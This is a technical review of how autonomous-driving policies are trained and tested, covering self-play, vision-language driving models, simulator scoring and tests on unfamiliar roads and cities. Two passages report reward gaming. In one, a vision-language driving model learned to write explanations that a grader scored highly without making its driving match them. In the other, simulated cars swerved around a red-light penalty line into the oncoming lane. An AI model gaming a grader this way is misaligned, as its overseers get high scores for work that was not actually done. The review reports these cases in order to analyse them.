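Less experience may not fully explain the result. That policy had only 57 years of simulated driving, but Sisask and colleagues' other network had 630 years and scored 18. Both networks were about a tenth of GigaFlow's size and had never trained on CARLA's maps. The cars sometimes stopped halfway round tight bends, which the researchers suspect were unlike anything in Tartu.

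The better policy hit other vehicles about as rarely as GigaFlow did. It lost most of its points for other errors, such as wrong turns and traffic violations. In the simulator, a red light is a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, and cars lose points for crossing it. Some cars learned to drive round the line by swinging into the oncoming lane. Most of the recorded red-light offences, however, occurred because CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light changes.

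Other failures came from relying on cooperation. A car would pull out to overtake in front of an oncoming vehicle, and both would brake and stay stopped. If copies of the same policy had been driving both cars, one would presumably have given way.

### New streets and camera images

Like other closed-loop training, self-play lets the policy practice dealing with the results of its own mistakes. Random starting positions and erratic drivers add situations that a competent policy would rarely get into on its own. The policy receives only lane points, road edges and boxes, all measured from its own position, which makes new streets less unfamiliar. A junction in Pittsburgh may have a new overall shape, but its individual curves and gaps resemble ones the policy has encountered many times.

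Wu and colleagues tested this by training separate policies on different maps and trying each one elsewhere. The policy trained on five synthetic CARLA towns averaged a safety score of 0.722 out of 1, and the best policy trained on real maps averaged 0.740. Each average is based on about 100 scenes per location, so small differences mean little. The problems in Tartu suggest that the variety of training maps still matters when the rest of the training is less thorough.

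None of this tests whether a policy can understand a camera image, because GigaFlow receives a list of objects and a map. It doesn't have to recognise a cyclist in the rain or work out which lane a faded arrow refers to. The nuPlan and Waymax data do contain some errors from real perception software, such as missing traffic lights and objects that appear late, and GigaFlow coped with those.

Training on images at the same scale would also be very slow. At the speeds Rowe and colleagues reported, a trillion decisions with HUGSIM's realistic images would take one graphics processor roughly 600 years.

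### Whether human data is still needed

The main argument for human data, as *SPACeR* (2025) gives it, is that a policy trained only to maximise rewards may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. Copies of a policy can avoid each other by following any shared rule, even one that no human follows.

In Tartu, Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and another approaching from a side road with a give-way line. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. When they hid the lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one encounter. The copies of the policy had settled on some other way of deciding who goes first, which a human driver on the main road would not expect.

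TerraZero's reward penalises running red lights and ignoring stop signs. A reward for giving way is harder to define, because a car may drive straight on if nobody is coming. Sisask and colleagues had not found a general way to determine whether a car had yielded, and they suggest learning such behaviour from human data.

A policy can follow some local driving conventions without demonstrations because the map contains them. Cars drive on the left in Singapore, yet a TerraZero policy trained only on US maps scored 0.747 for realism there, almost the same as one whose training included Singapore (0.748). The US-trained policy had learned to follow the direction of the lanes, whichever side they were on.

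The realism score comes from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which measures how probable the recorded human movements are under the distribution of a policy's simulated movements. In the 2023 version, GigaFlow scored 0.619, the best imitation model in the same comparison scored 0.659, and the recorded humans scored 0.722. A policy that never moves scored 0.501, so GigaFlow's score was only about halfway between that policy's and the humans'. GigaFlow was weakest on speed, where it scored 0.26 and the humans scored 0.56.

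The 2024 version allows a more direct test of what human data adds. SPACeR uses self-play but also rewards movements that are likely under a model trained on human recordings. CAT-K learned by imitation.

| Method | Vehicle realism | Vehicle collisions (%) | Pedestrian and cyclist realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with a task reward only | 0.710 | 3.8 | 0.648 |
| SPACeR | 0.741 | 3.6 | 0.729 |
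| TerraZero | 0.740 | 0.6 | 0.688 |
| CAT-K | 0.766 | 6.0 | not reported |

The human-trained model made self-play more realistic without making it less safe. For vehicles, TerraZero was equally realistic using randomisation and a more detailed reward, which supports the claim that self-play can produce much of what demonstrations provide. It did less well for pedestrians and cyclists, whose habits may be harder to learn from rewards. CAT-K was the most realistic for vehicles but collided ten times as often as TerraZero.

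There is much less evidence about how self-play policies behave in human traffic. No human decides how the other cars respond in the benchmarks that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe as driving among human drivers. In nuPlan, these cars start where humans were and then follow the middle of a lane, while in Waymax they follow the humans' recorded paths. Versions of the Intelligent Driver Model set their speed in both. A policy trained among copies of itself can have trouble even with rule-based cars. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tested self-play planners in both kinds of traffic during training, and the gap in at-fault collisions between the two remained after 100 billion steps. It names GigaFlow's random reward weights as a promising remedy because they make the copies behave less alike.

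If a policy does need human data, it may not need much. GigaFlow's driving style depends on 12 adjustable numbers, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest tuning them until the policy drives like a particular person. Fitting 12 numbers should take far fewer recordings of human driving than training a network with millions of parameters. But tuning can only select among styles that self-play has already produced. If none of them includes giving way to traffic on the main road, the policy has to learn that separately.

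## Vision-language driving models before and after reinforcement learning: tests in AlpaSim

GigaFlow's policy practised driving on an enormous scale but never had to interpret a camera image. Vision-language models, by contrast, learn from huge collections of images and text, mostly unrelated to driving, so they can recognise a school bus or read a roadworks sign before they learn to plan a path. Several companies are turning these models into end-to-end driving policies, hoping that this general knowledge will help in scenes that are rare in driving recordings.

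The conversion relies mostly on imitation. Engineers train the model on questions and answers about road scenes. They then attach a planner, a smaller network that uses the model's internal features to output a path, and train it to copy human drivers. Reinforcement learning comes last and uses far less data. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team and Huazhong University of Science and Technology, trains its model to imitate 2.83 million recorded examples and then uses reinforcement learning on about 30,000 scenes.

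Its planner uses flow matching, a close relative of the diffusion method in RAD-2. For each example, the training program mixes the human's path $\tau_1$ with random noise $\tau_0$:

$$\tau_t=(1-t)\,\tau_0+t\,\tau_1$$

The network learns to recover the human's path from the mixture. To plan, it starts from pure noise at $t=0$ and moves towards a clean path at $t=1$ in ten steps.

### How AlpaSim scores a drive

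AlpaSim is NVIDIA's open-source simulator for end-to-end policies. Like RAD's training scenes, its streets are Gaussian-splatting reconstructions of recorded drives. A controller steers the simulated car along the policy's latest plan, and the other road users repeat their recorded movements.

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's report on its first reasoning model for driving, defines the usual measures. A drive ends when the car leaves the road or has a close encounter with another road user. The AlpaSim score is the average distance between these events:

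$$S=\frac{\text{kilometres driven}}{\text{off-road events}+\text{close encounters}}$$

The all-event score counts every close encounter. The at-fault score leaves out those the car did not cause, such as when another vehicle hits it from behind. Suppose a policy covers 10 km over 100 scenes, leaves the road in 10 of them and has close encounters in 30, 10 of which are its fault. Its all-event score is 10/40 = 0.25 and its at-fault score is 10/20 = 0.5.

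The at-fault score is usually fairer under log replay, but it does not reflect the danger of stopping for no reason. To avoid counting errors caused by poor rendering, NVIDIA also ignores events more than 4 metres from the recorded path, so some of the worst departures do not affect the score.

The tests differ in what they keep out of training. NVIDIA tested Alpamayo-R1 on 75 difficult scenes from regions that it had kept out of training. The 2026 AlpaSim challenge, which NVIDIA runs with KE:SAI and the University of Hong Kong, uses private scenes that are new to the entrants. For the larger of its two tracks, NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) lists scenes from nine countries, including Japan, Sweden and the United States. Entrants can apparently train on other scenes from these countries.

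The challenge ranks entries by a Policy Capability Score. *Lao Siji* (2026), a report on one of the entries, describes the score as an estimate from item response theory, a method from exam design. The method estimates the difficulty of the questions (here, driving scenes) and the ability of the candidates (the entries) together, so failing an easy scene can be stronger evidence about an entry's ability than failing a hard one.

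### What the reward changed in Alpamayo-R1

Alpamayo-R1 writes a short explanation before it plans, such as "slow down because the car ahead is braking". NVIDIA trained it on recorded driving with explanations of this kind, which people and other language models had written. It then used GRPO with a reward that has three parts:

- A large reasoning model grades the explanation from 0 to 5 against a reference explanation.
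- A rule checks whether the path does what the explanation says, and gives 1 if it does and 0 if not.
- A path score penalises distance from the human's path, collisions and jerky movement.

NVIDIA measured the effect on a small version of the model with 0.5 billion parameters. The table compares this version's most likely path with the recorded one, without closed-loop driving.

| Training | Distance from human path (m) | Explanation grade | Path matches explanation | Close encounters (%) |
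|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9 |
| Explanation reward | 2.19 | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8 |
| Explanation and matching rewards | 1.92 | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2 |
| All three rewards | 1.94 | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7 |

Rewarding only the explanations improved them, but they matched the driving less often. The model had learned to write explanations that the grader scored highly without changing its path to match. The matching reward fixed this, but close encounters fell substantially only when NVIDIA added the path score, which penalises collisions directly.

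The closed-loop results in *Alpamayo-R1* compare a model that writes explanations with one that outputs only a path, rather than the same model before and after reinforcement learning. The widely quoted reductions of 35% in off-road events and 25% in close encounters come from only 75 scenes. Off-road events fell from about 13 scenes (17%) to about 8 (11%), and close encounters from about 3 (4%) to about 2 (3%). The at-fault score barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.87.

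A larger test also found that explanations help, but not that they reduce off-road driving. *TacitVLA* (Lu, You and colleagues, 2026) trained otherwise identical policies with and without explanations and ran them on the challenge's 441 public scenes. Explanations raised the share of scenes passed from 50% to 56%, while the off-road rate stayed close to 9%. A third policy, which learned to write explanations but planned without using them, also passed 56%. The benefit therefore came from training on richer demonstrations, with no reward involved.

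### Which released models include the reward stage

The 10-billion-parameter weights that NVIDIA first released, as Alpamayo 1, were trained only by imitation. Alpamayo 1.5, released in March 2026, adds reinforcement learning. But the gains from this stage listed on its model card, 45% for the quality of explanations and 37% for how well the driving matches them, are the same as those from the 0.5-billion-parameter experiment. The card still contains a drafting note to update the number once there is a 10-billion-parameter model.

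Tests of the released models do not show a benefit from the reward stage either. When the Qwen team ran both models on 916 AlpaSim scenes, Alpamayo-R1 had an at-fault score of 0.58 and Alpamayo 1.5 had 0.45. The team probably used the public weights for Alpamayo-R1, which were trained without reinforcement learning. If so, the model without reinforcement learning drove better. But NVIDIA also changed the underlying vision-language model in Alpamayo 1.5 and added support for navigation instructions and different numbers of cameras, so the comparison does not show that the reward did harm. KE:SAI's much smaller imitation policy also beat both models in AlpaSim.

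Scores from different AlpaSim tests are hard to compare. NVIDIA reports a score of 0.81 for Alpamayo 1.5 on 910 scenes, far above either score that the Qwen team measured. The choice of controller may explain part of such a gap. In the challenge organisers' reference runs, which *TacitVLA* cites, an older policy called VaVAM passed 15% of scenes with the competition's controller and 42% with a simpler one. The tests also use different scenes, and *DriveFoundry* (2026) uses 1,607 from a later release.

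NVIDIA also used reinforcement learning for the next model, Alpamayo 2 Super, which it has released for commercial use. Leiphone's *英伟达博客发声* reports a 48.9% improvement in closed-loop performance for the newer Alpamayo 2 Edge, but that figure does not isolate the effect of the reward.

### Qwen-Drive-1.0 before and after

Qwen-Drive-1.0 allows a cleaner comparison because the Qwen team tested the same model before and after reinforcement learning. During that stage, the team kept the vision-language model frozen and continued training only the planner, which has about 1.1 billion parameters.

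For each recorded moment, the planner proposes eight paths, and GRPO makes the better ones more likely. This requires a probability for each path, but the planner's ten steps always produce the same path from the same initial noise. The engineers therefore add fresh noise to the last three steps. This noise only shifts or bends the path smoothly, because separate noise at each of its 50 points would mostly make it jitter. Each noisy step typically moves a point about 1.7 metres along the road and 26 centimetres sideways.

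The reward depends on which dataset a scene comes from. Every scene's reward includes a term for distance from the human driver's path. The reward also includes the NAVSIM score for 15,000 NAVSIM scenes, and a score based on people's ratings of alternative paths for 479 Waymo scenes. Another 15,000 scenes, from the NVIDIA dataset PAI-AV that also supplies AlpaSim's streets, apparently use only the distance term. The explicit penalties for collisions and leaving the road therefore came from NAVSIM, which was recorded on different streets with different cameras.

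The table shows the Qwen team's results in AlpaSim. All rates are percentages of the 916 scenes, and progress measures how much of each scene the car completed.

| Model | Off-road | Close encounters, all | Close encounters, at fault | Progress | All-event score | At-fault score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Drive-1.0, imitation only | 24 | 38 | 12 | 54 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Qwen-Drive-1.0, after rewards | 12 | 41 | 11 | 48 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
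| Alpamayo-R1 | 17 | 19 | 6 | 67 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16 | 37 | 11 | 59 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| DriveWAM | 8 | 56 | 5 | 35 | 0.10 | 0.53 |

The number of scenes in which the vehicle went off-road fell from about 220 to 110, a drop far too large to be due to chance. At-fault encounters fell by one percentage point, or about nine scenes, which could easily be chance.

The car also drove a shorter average distance per scene, down from about 98 metres to 85, as calculated by multiplying a score by the matching event rate. Without that drop, the at-fault score would have reached about 0.42. The off-road rate per kilometre still fell by roughly 40%, so slower driving accounts for only a small part of the improvement.

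The all-event score did not improve because the distance driven fell by nearly the same proportion as total events, which dropped from 62 to 53 per hundred scenes. Encounters that were not the car's fault rose from 26% to 30% of scenes. As with BC-SAC, slower driving makes rear-end crashes more likely under log replay. Drives that no longer end off the road also last longer, which leaves more time for an encounter.

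Distance also explains why the tuned model still scores below Alpamayo 1.5. The tuned model had fewer at-fault and off-road events per hundred scenes (23 against 27), but Alpamayo 1.5 drove farther, about 120 metres per scene. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* suggests that the timing of the camera images may matter, because Alpamayo 1.5 receives closely spaced images from the last 0.4 seconds, while Qwen-Drive receives four images half a second apart. Alpamayo 1.5 was also trained on 80,000 hours of driving, whereas Qwen-Drive's PAI-AV clips total about 900 hours.

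The results for DriveWAM, a model that also learns to predict future video, show why policies should not be ranked by the at-fault score alone. DriveWAM scored 0.53, well above the tuned Qwen-Drive, although it often stood still or moved only briefly. In the simulation, this led to close encounters with other vehicles in 56% of scenes.

### How a reward on recorded scenes can help in closed loop

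During the reward stage, Qwen-Drive plans from a position that a human driver reached in a recording, receives a score, and moves on to another recording. It never carries out its plans, so it gets no practice at recovering from its own errors. Even so, its off-road rate in closed loop halved.

One likely reason is that the reward makes initial errors rarer. Suppose the imitated planner cuts a bend and passes 20 centimetres from the kerb. The random sideways shifts push some of its eight proposals over the edge, where they get a NAVSIM score of zero. Proposals that leave more room avoid this penalty, so training moves the plan away from the kerb, even though the score doesn't directly reward extra room. In closed loop, the car can then be 30 centimetres off its planned line and still be on the road. In terms of Ross and Bagnell's bound, this lowers the error rate $\epsilon$ without changing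 how quickly an error grows.

The NAVSIM results fit this explanation. The off-road failure rate on NAVSIM fell from 3.4% to 1.8%, close to the halving in AlpaSim, while the collision component barely changed in either test. Training with a reward on recorded scenes seems to have reduced the same type of error in AlpaSim as it did on those scenes.

Progress rose from 82.4 to 84.8 on NAVSIM but fell by six points in AlpaSim. NAVSIM starts every plan at the human's speed. In AlpaSim, each plan starts from the speed that the previous plans produced, so a slight tendency to slow down can build up over a drive. The PAI-AV scenes also had no explicit reward for progress, so the planner may have learned to keep moving mainly in scenes that look like NAVSIM's.

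Rewards can also improve results on the training scenes much more than on other scenes. On the Waymo scenes whose human ratings supplied the reward, the rating score rose by 0.50, from 7.95 to 8.45, and passed the human drivers' 8.13. On Waymo's separate test scenes, which are a better guide to performance on new scenes, it rose by 0.13, from 7.78 to 7.91.

### Training inside AlpaSim: KAIST's AXE

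The alternative is to let the policy drive in AlpaSim and reward it according to how it drives. NVIDIA has released AlpaGym for this. In its example, the reward increases with progress, falls by 10 for a collision and by 5 for leaving the road, and includes a small penalty for distance from the human's path. AlpaGym's guide explains how to run the training but gives no driving results.

*AXE* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), from the South Korean university KAIST, describes a challenge entry trained this way. The policy has 48.3 million parameters and takes images from five cameras. It scores each of 8,192 fixed paths, and the car follows the one with the highest score. The policy is not a vision-language model, although the team used one to find useful training clips.

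After imitation, Lim and colleagues froze the whole policy and added 0.54 million new parameters, about 1% of its size, using a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). If a layer of the network multiplies its input by a large matrix $W$, LoRA replaces $W$ with

$$W'=W+BA$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. A 256-by-256 matrix has 65,536 numbers, but if $B$ has eight columns and $A$ eight rows, the two contain only 4,096. Training changes $A$ and $B$ and leaves $W$ alone, so engineers can recover the original policy by removing the addition.

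PPO then trained the new parameters on AlpaSim drives, with two decisions a second. The reward at each decision is

$$r_t=\text{RC}_t\cdot\text{LD}_t-\text{Cor}_t-T_t$$

RC is the share of the route completed, and LD measures the car's lateral alignment with the route. Cor is a penalty for being 1 to 4 metres to the side of the route. $T$ is 1 if the car collides, leaves the road or crosses a boundary, any of which also ends the drive. With a discount factor of 0.951, a penalty three seconds away keeps 74% of its weight, compared with about 2% in BC-SAC. AXE can therefore learn from mistakes whose consequences take longer to appear.

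#### The KL penalty

A small set of new parameters can still change the driving a great deal, so Lim and colleagues also penalise the tuned policy for moving away from the imitated one. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

$$\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

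Here $\pi_\theta(a)$ is the tuned policy's probability for path $a$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$ is the imitated policy's. The sum covers the 256 best candidates, and training subtracts 0.02 times the result from its objective. *Alpamayo-R1* uses the same kind of penalty.

The penalty is much larger when tuning moves probability to an action the human drivers rarely took. Suppose a van ahead is slowing, and the policy learned by imitation gives probabilities of 0.70 to carrying on, 0.25 to braking and 0.05 to swerving. If tuning changes these to 0.40, 0.55 and 0.05, the divergence is 0.21 and the penalty is 0.004. If tuning instead makes swerving the most likely choice, with probabilities of 0.07, 0.03 and 0.90, the divergence is 2.38 and the penalty is 0.048.

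Even the larger penalty is much smaller than the loss of 1 for a crash, so the policy can change its behaviour where doing so reliably prevents a crash. On a quiet road, the penalty keeps the policy close to the driving it copied.

BC-SAC's imitation term applies only to recorded situations, while the KL penalty also applies wherever the tuned policy drives. The drawback of this wider coverage is that, after the car has drifted towards a kerb, the penalty still pulls the tuned policy towards the imitated policy, whose actions there may be little better than guesses. A small weight such as 0.02 limits this effect.

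#### No measured gain

Unlike Qwen-Drive, AXE is trained on the results of its own plans, including views from places where no human drove. Training covered 30,894 drives and took about 34.5 hours on eight H100 processors. The last part of training used only the 894 scenes in which the policy sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, since these give the clearest contrast between good and bad choices.

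However, Lim and colleagues report neither a challenge score nor a comparison with the same policy before reinforcement learning. Their entry is therefore an example of the method, not evidence that it works better than training with a reward on recorded scenes. RAD's drop in collisions after a similar stage is better evidence for training policies in reconstructed streets.

A score on AlpaSim's public scenes would not settle the matter either, because the policy evidently trained on the validation scenes. Lim and colleagues describe 1,761 scenes for training and 441 for validation, but their main training run used 2,202, the sum of the two. Only the private scenes could therefore test the policy fairly.

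### A U-turn and a red light

Two of the limits Lim and colleagues acknowledge show which errors this kind of practice can't correct. The first comes from the list of paths, which they built by grouping four-second stretches of recorded driving, plus mirror images of the rare turns and lane changes. Each path represents at least five examples on average. Human drivers seldom make tight U-turns, so the list has none.

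Suppose the route requires a U-turn on a road 12 metres wide, and the car can physically turn within 11 metres. If the tightest path on the list follows a circle 16 metres across, the car will reach the far kerb before completing the turn. Replanning doesn't help, because every new plan comes from the same list. In training, the car would leave the road and lose a point each time, but PPO can only change which listed path gets the highest score. The policy might learn to stop before the kerb but could not learn to make the turn.

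Traffic lights are a different problem, because the list does contain paths that stop. The planner learns to predict whether each path avoids collisions, stays on the road and makes progress, but none of these labels includes the state of the light. Each path's final score is the product of the three predictions plus 0.02 times a score for how closely it resembles the human's path.

At a red light with no crossing traffic, the planner might predict progress of 0.1 for stopping and 0.9 for driving on, with both paths safe and on the road. Even if stopping matches the human perfectly, it scores only 0.1 + 0.02 = 0.12, while driving on scores 0.9. The human demonstrations correctly show stopping, but they have almost no weight in the final choice.

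Training in the simulator does not correct this, because the reward has no term for red lights and increases as the car completes more of its route. A car that runs a red light loses no reward unless it hits someone. The AlpaSim score would not show the violation either, since it counts only off-road events and close encounters.

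## Roads and conditions missing from training: CARNOVEL and later tests

AXE can't make a tight U-turn because the recordings used to build its list of paths contained too few tight U-turns. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) built a test for such gaps in training data in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* Two leading imitation policies trained in one CARLA town completed almost every route in a second. But the second town, like the new town in Codevilla and colleagues' test, mostly had familiar kinds of road in a different layout.

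The new test, CARNOVEL, uses kinds of road that the training town lacks. The policies learn from CARLA's autopilot in that town and are then tested on roundabouts, hills, turns that aren't right-angled, and a busier town. Each of these four groups has 4 to 11 pairs of start and destination, with ten drives per pair. A drive succeeds only if the car arrives without a collision or traffic violation. The table gives success rates in percent.

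| Policy | Unusual turns | Busy town | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional imitation learning | 66 | 5 | 60 | 20 |
| Learning by Cheating, camera student | 0 | 20 | 50 | 8 |
| Learning by Cheating, privileged teacher | 3 | 65 | 5 | 0 |
| Deep imitative model (one network) | 74 | 47 | 70 | 20 |
| Several networks, most optimistic | 69 | 51 | 75 | 6 |
| Several networks, average | 84 | 65 | 98 | 38 |
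| Several networks, most pessimistic | 87 | 63 | 88 | 42 |

The privileged teacher never completed a roundabout even though it had exact positions from the simulator, so better perception alone would not have solved the problem. Because all of these policies learned by imitation, CARNOVEL gives no direct evidence about learning from rewards.

### Trusting the most pessimistic model

The last two rows are versions of robust imitative planning, the first of two remedies that Filos and colleagues proposed. They train several networks on differently resampled copies of the same demonstrations, each from different random starting parameters. Network $k$ estimates $q_k(y\mid x)$, which measures how likely the expert would be to drive path $y$ in scene $x$. Leaving out a term that draws the path towards the destination, the pessimistic version follows

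$$y^*=\arg\max_y\ \min_k\ \log q_k(y\mid x)$$

It rates each path by the lowest score any network gives it, then takes the path whose lowest score is highest. As an example with invented scores, suppose a car with three networks reaches its first roundabout and compares two paths.

| Path | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the island | −1 | −1 | −10 | −4 | −10 | 18 |
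| Round the curve | −5 | −4 | −6 | −5 | −6 | 0.7 |

A car with only the first or second model would drive onto the island. Averaging the scores would lead to the same mistake here, because two high scores outweigh one very low one. The pessimistic rule picks the curve, since −6 is better than −10.

In CARNOVEL, the rule for combining the networks mattered more than having several of them. On roundabouts, using the most optimistic network gave 3 successes in 50 drives, using the most pessimistic gave 21, and using a single network gave 10. Averaging did nearly as well as pessimism on roundabouts and better on hills, so extreme caution isn't essential. The margins on unusual turns are small compared with their standard errors of 11 to 14 points, and even the best version failed on more than half of the roundabout drives.

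The planner starts from a rough path and adjusts it step by step to raise the score. Filos and colleagues also tried having it choose from 64 fixed paths taken from the autopilot's driving. This was 20 times faster and just as good in familiar scenes, but noticeably worse in unfamiliar ones, where the right path was often not among the 64.

### Asking an expert when the models disagree

Sometimes no path satisfies all the networks. The second remedy, called AdaRIP, measures their disagreement about the chosen path:

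$$u(y^*)=\text{Var}_k\big[\log q_k(y^*\mid x)\big]$$

If this variance exceeds a threshold, the program requests a path from an expert and the car follows it. The program also stores that path and uses it to update the networks during the drive. With a threshold of 5, the car in the example would take the curve without the expert's help. If a fallen tree blocked the curve and left only paths with a variance near 18, the program would request a path from the expert. The method resembles DAgger, but the expert labels only the situations in which the variance exceeds the threshold.

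Filos and colleagues tested whether disagreement among the networks gives enough warning of a crash. They collected 50 crashes for each method and looked at its uncertainty four seconds earlier. Disagreement was a useful warning, but the score from a single network was not. On the CARNOVEL tasks where the basic method had done worst, AdaRIP's success rate rose as the expert supplied more demonstrations.

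The expert in this experiment was CARLA's autopilot, which can take over instantly. A person might need most of the four seconds to do so, and Spencer and colleagues found that people provide poor labels when they aren't in control of the car. Filos and colleagues also acknowledge that the updates can make the networks forget earlier skills and that the method may need many demonstrations.

A harder problem is that all the networks can be wrong in the same way. Resampling changes how often each recording appears, but it can't add roundabouts if none were recorded. If every network has learned to head for the road on the far side of a junction, the path across the island might score −2, −2.1 and −1.9. Its lowest score would then beat the curve's, and the variance would be below 0.01, so the car would drive onto the island without requesting help. Low disagreement means that the networks learned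 the same thing from the data, which may still be wrong in a new place.

### A wall with a picture of a road on it

Policies built by different teams can also fail in the same situation. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) placed a wall across a CARLA road, usually with a large photograph of a road on it. All four policies examined in detail had nearly perfect scores on the ordinary version of the route and scored zero with the wall. One, TransFuser++, has a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and had a clear return from the wall. Another, PlanT 2.0, uses exact object positions instead of images.

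The wall is one of 17 new kinds of situation in Fail2Drive, which has 100 pairs of routes averaging 219 metres. Each pair has an ordinary route and an altered one, with the same location and traffic. Across seven learned policies, the success rate was on average 22.8% lower on the altered routes, relative to the ordinary ones. The drop was less than 2% for a rule-based expert that Gerstenecker and colleagues extended to handle the new situations, so the altered routes are drivable.

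The size of the drop depended heavily on what had changed. For the four policies, the combined score (the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate) fell by:

- 54% when the situation called for behaviour rare in the training data, such as waiting at a fully blocked road
- 34% when the car had to steer around unfamiliar obstacles
- 7% when it had to slow for something with an unfamiliar appearance, such as a deer instead of a pedestrian

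Irrelevant objects, such as a construction site in the next lane, had little effect.

PlanT 2.0 lost 25% overall, more than any of the camera policies, even though it receives exact positions as input. At one construction site it scored 100 with traffic cones and 0 without them, although the large warning board still blocked the lane. It had evidently learned to go around cones rather than around anything in its way.

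Gerstenecker and colleagues did not compare any policy with and without reinforcement learning. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) show what further training on a policy's own mistakes can add. They let SimLingo, a vision-language policy, drive CARLA's training routes with an expert ready to take over. AdaRIP calls the expert when its networks disagree, whereas RoG-DAgger does so when a short physical forecast indicates that braking alone would no longer prevent a crash but a change of path still would. In a second round of driving, they let the failures happen and labeled the moments before them with what the expert would have done.

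After training on about 51,000 of these examples, the policy completed 66% of Fail2Drive's altered routes, up from 55%. Its completion rate on the familiar routes barely changed, from 79% to 80%. It also learned to stop at fully blocked roads, which did not appear on its training routes. Zhong and colleagues also replaced SimLingo's underlying language model, which could account for some of the difference, but they found that the two versions performed comparably before the extra training.

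### From Boston to Singapore

In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test of rewards in a new place. They cloned a policy from 3,200 recorded scenes in Boston and tested it in closed loop in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. They then trained the same policy by self-play on a map of Singapore, without any recordings of Singapore drivers, a method they call NOMAD.

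The reward is 1 for reaching a goal and −0.75 for a collision or leaving the road. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the clone, as in AXE, but with the two distributions swapped. The penalty is largest when the policy gives low probability to an action that the clone gives high probability. The realism score is the Waymo measure on which GigaFlow scored lower than imitation.

| Training | Success in Singapore (%) | Realism |
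|---|---|---|
| None (constant speed and direction) | 19 | 0.615 |
| Imitation in Boston | 42 | 0.680 |
| Imitation in Singapore | 55 | 0.701 |
| Self-play in Singapore, no imitation | about 99 | 0.65–0.70 |
| Imitation in Boston, then self-play in Singapore | 87–94 | 0.757–0.770 |

Most of NOMAD's improvement over the cloned policy came from staying on the road. NOMAD left the road in 0.9% of drives, compared with 36% for the cloned policy. A policy trained by self-play without imitation reached more goals but drove less like a human, so the Boston recordings still helped make the driving more humanlike on another continent.

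Where the policy practised mattered a great deal. When Wang and colleagues ran the self-play in Boston instead, the policy improved much less in Singapore, and its realism hardly rose. Reinforcement learning had taught it mainly to handle Boston's streets. TerraZero's US-trained policy, however, was as realistic in Singapore as one that had practised there. TerraZero's more varied training may explain this, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

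The Singapore test scenes contain new traffic on familiar streets, because they all come from one district and NOMAD trained on its map. The policy also receives positions and lane data, so it never has to recognise an unfamiliar road sign. In the main test, copies of the policy drove all the moving vehicles. Under log replay, the policy's success rate was lower, but it still beat the clone by a wide margin.

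The clone's score of 42% is also only partly due to changing cities. A policy cloned from the same number of Singapore scenes reached only 55%, so changing cities accounts for about 13 points of the shortfall. The rest is probably because 3,200 scenes are few and cloning provides no practice at recovery.

*To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) shows the same problem in an open-loop test on four cities. In Singapore, a planner's largest sideways error averaged 5.9 metres without local data in its fine-tuning and 5.4 metres with it. In Boston, the version without local data did slightly better (1.7 metres against 2.1). These averages come from 50 scenes per city and vary widely, but they suggest that Singapore is hard for this planner whether or not it has trained there.

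Many published tests of camera policies don't include a new city. *CityGen* (2026) notes that the standard split of nuScenes, a widely used dataset, puts scenes from both Boston and Singapore in training and in testing. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) separates the cities for training and testing. When trained only in Boston, the camera policy SparseDrive had an average path error of 0.61 metres there and between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in three Singapore districts. The share of its planned paths that hit something rose from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%.

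Adapting the network during the test reduced the errors in Singapore to between 0.90 and 1.25 metres. *RoCA* (2025) instead adds a module that estimates uncertainty. It more than halved the collision rate of another Boston-trained policy in Singapore without adaptation. Both results are open-loop, and neither method uses a reward.

### Gains beyond the practised routes

*MindDrive* (2025) compares one vision-language policy before and after reinforcement learning in CARLA. On the routes used for reinforcement learning, its driving score rose by 5.3 points and its success rate rose from 29.6% to 38.6%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 44 routes, in which case the gain in success rate amounts to four more completed drives. On the remaining routes, the success rate rose by 4.7 points, about half as much, and the driving score by only 1.1. Splitting the routes this way tests whether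 the policy memorised them, but not how well it drives on a new kind of road.

Changing towns can be much harder. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) tested policies that had learned from rewards in one small CARLA town. In four other towns, which include a motorway and a multi-level layout, three of these policies averaged success rates of 14.3%, 6.8% and 5.8%. The least successful of the three crashed at the lowest average speed, 4.9 km/h compared with about 11 km/h for the other two. A reward for safe driving may therefore make crashes in an unfamiliar town less severe without teaching the car to drive there successfully.

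Leading policies struggle even with ordinary junctions in simulations reconstructed from real streets. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) collected 269 turns from the simulators AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey. Five policies had a "home" simulator, where their developers had trained them or reported results. They passed an average of 64% of turns in their home simulator and 36% in the other two. Some had never trained on scenes from their home simulator, so part of the advantage may come from developers choosing the version that scored best there.

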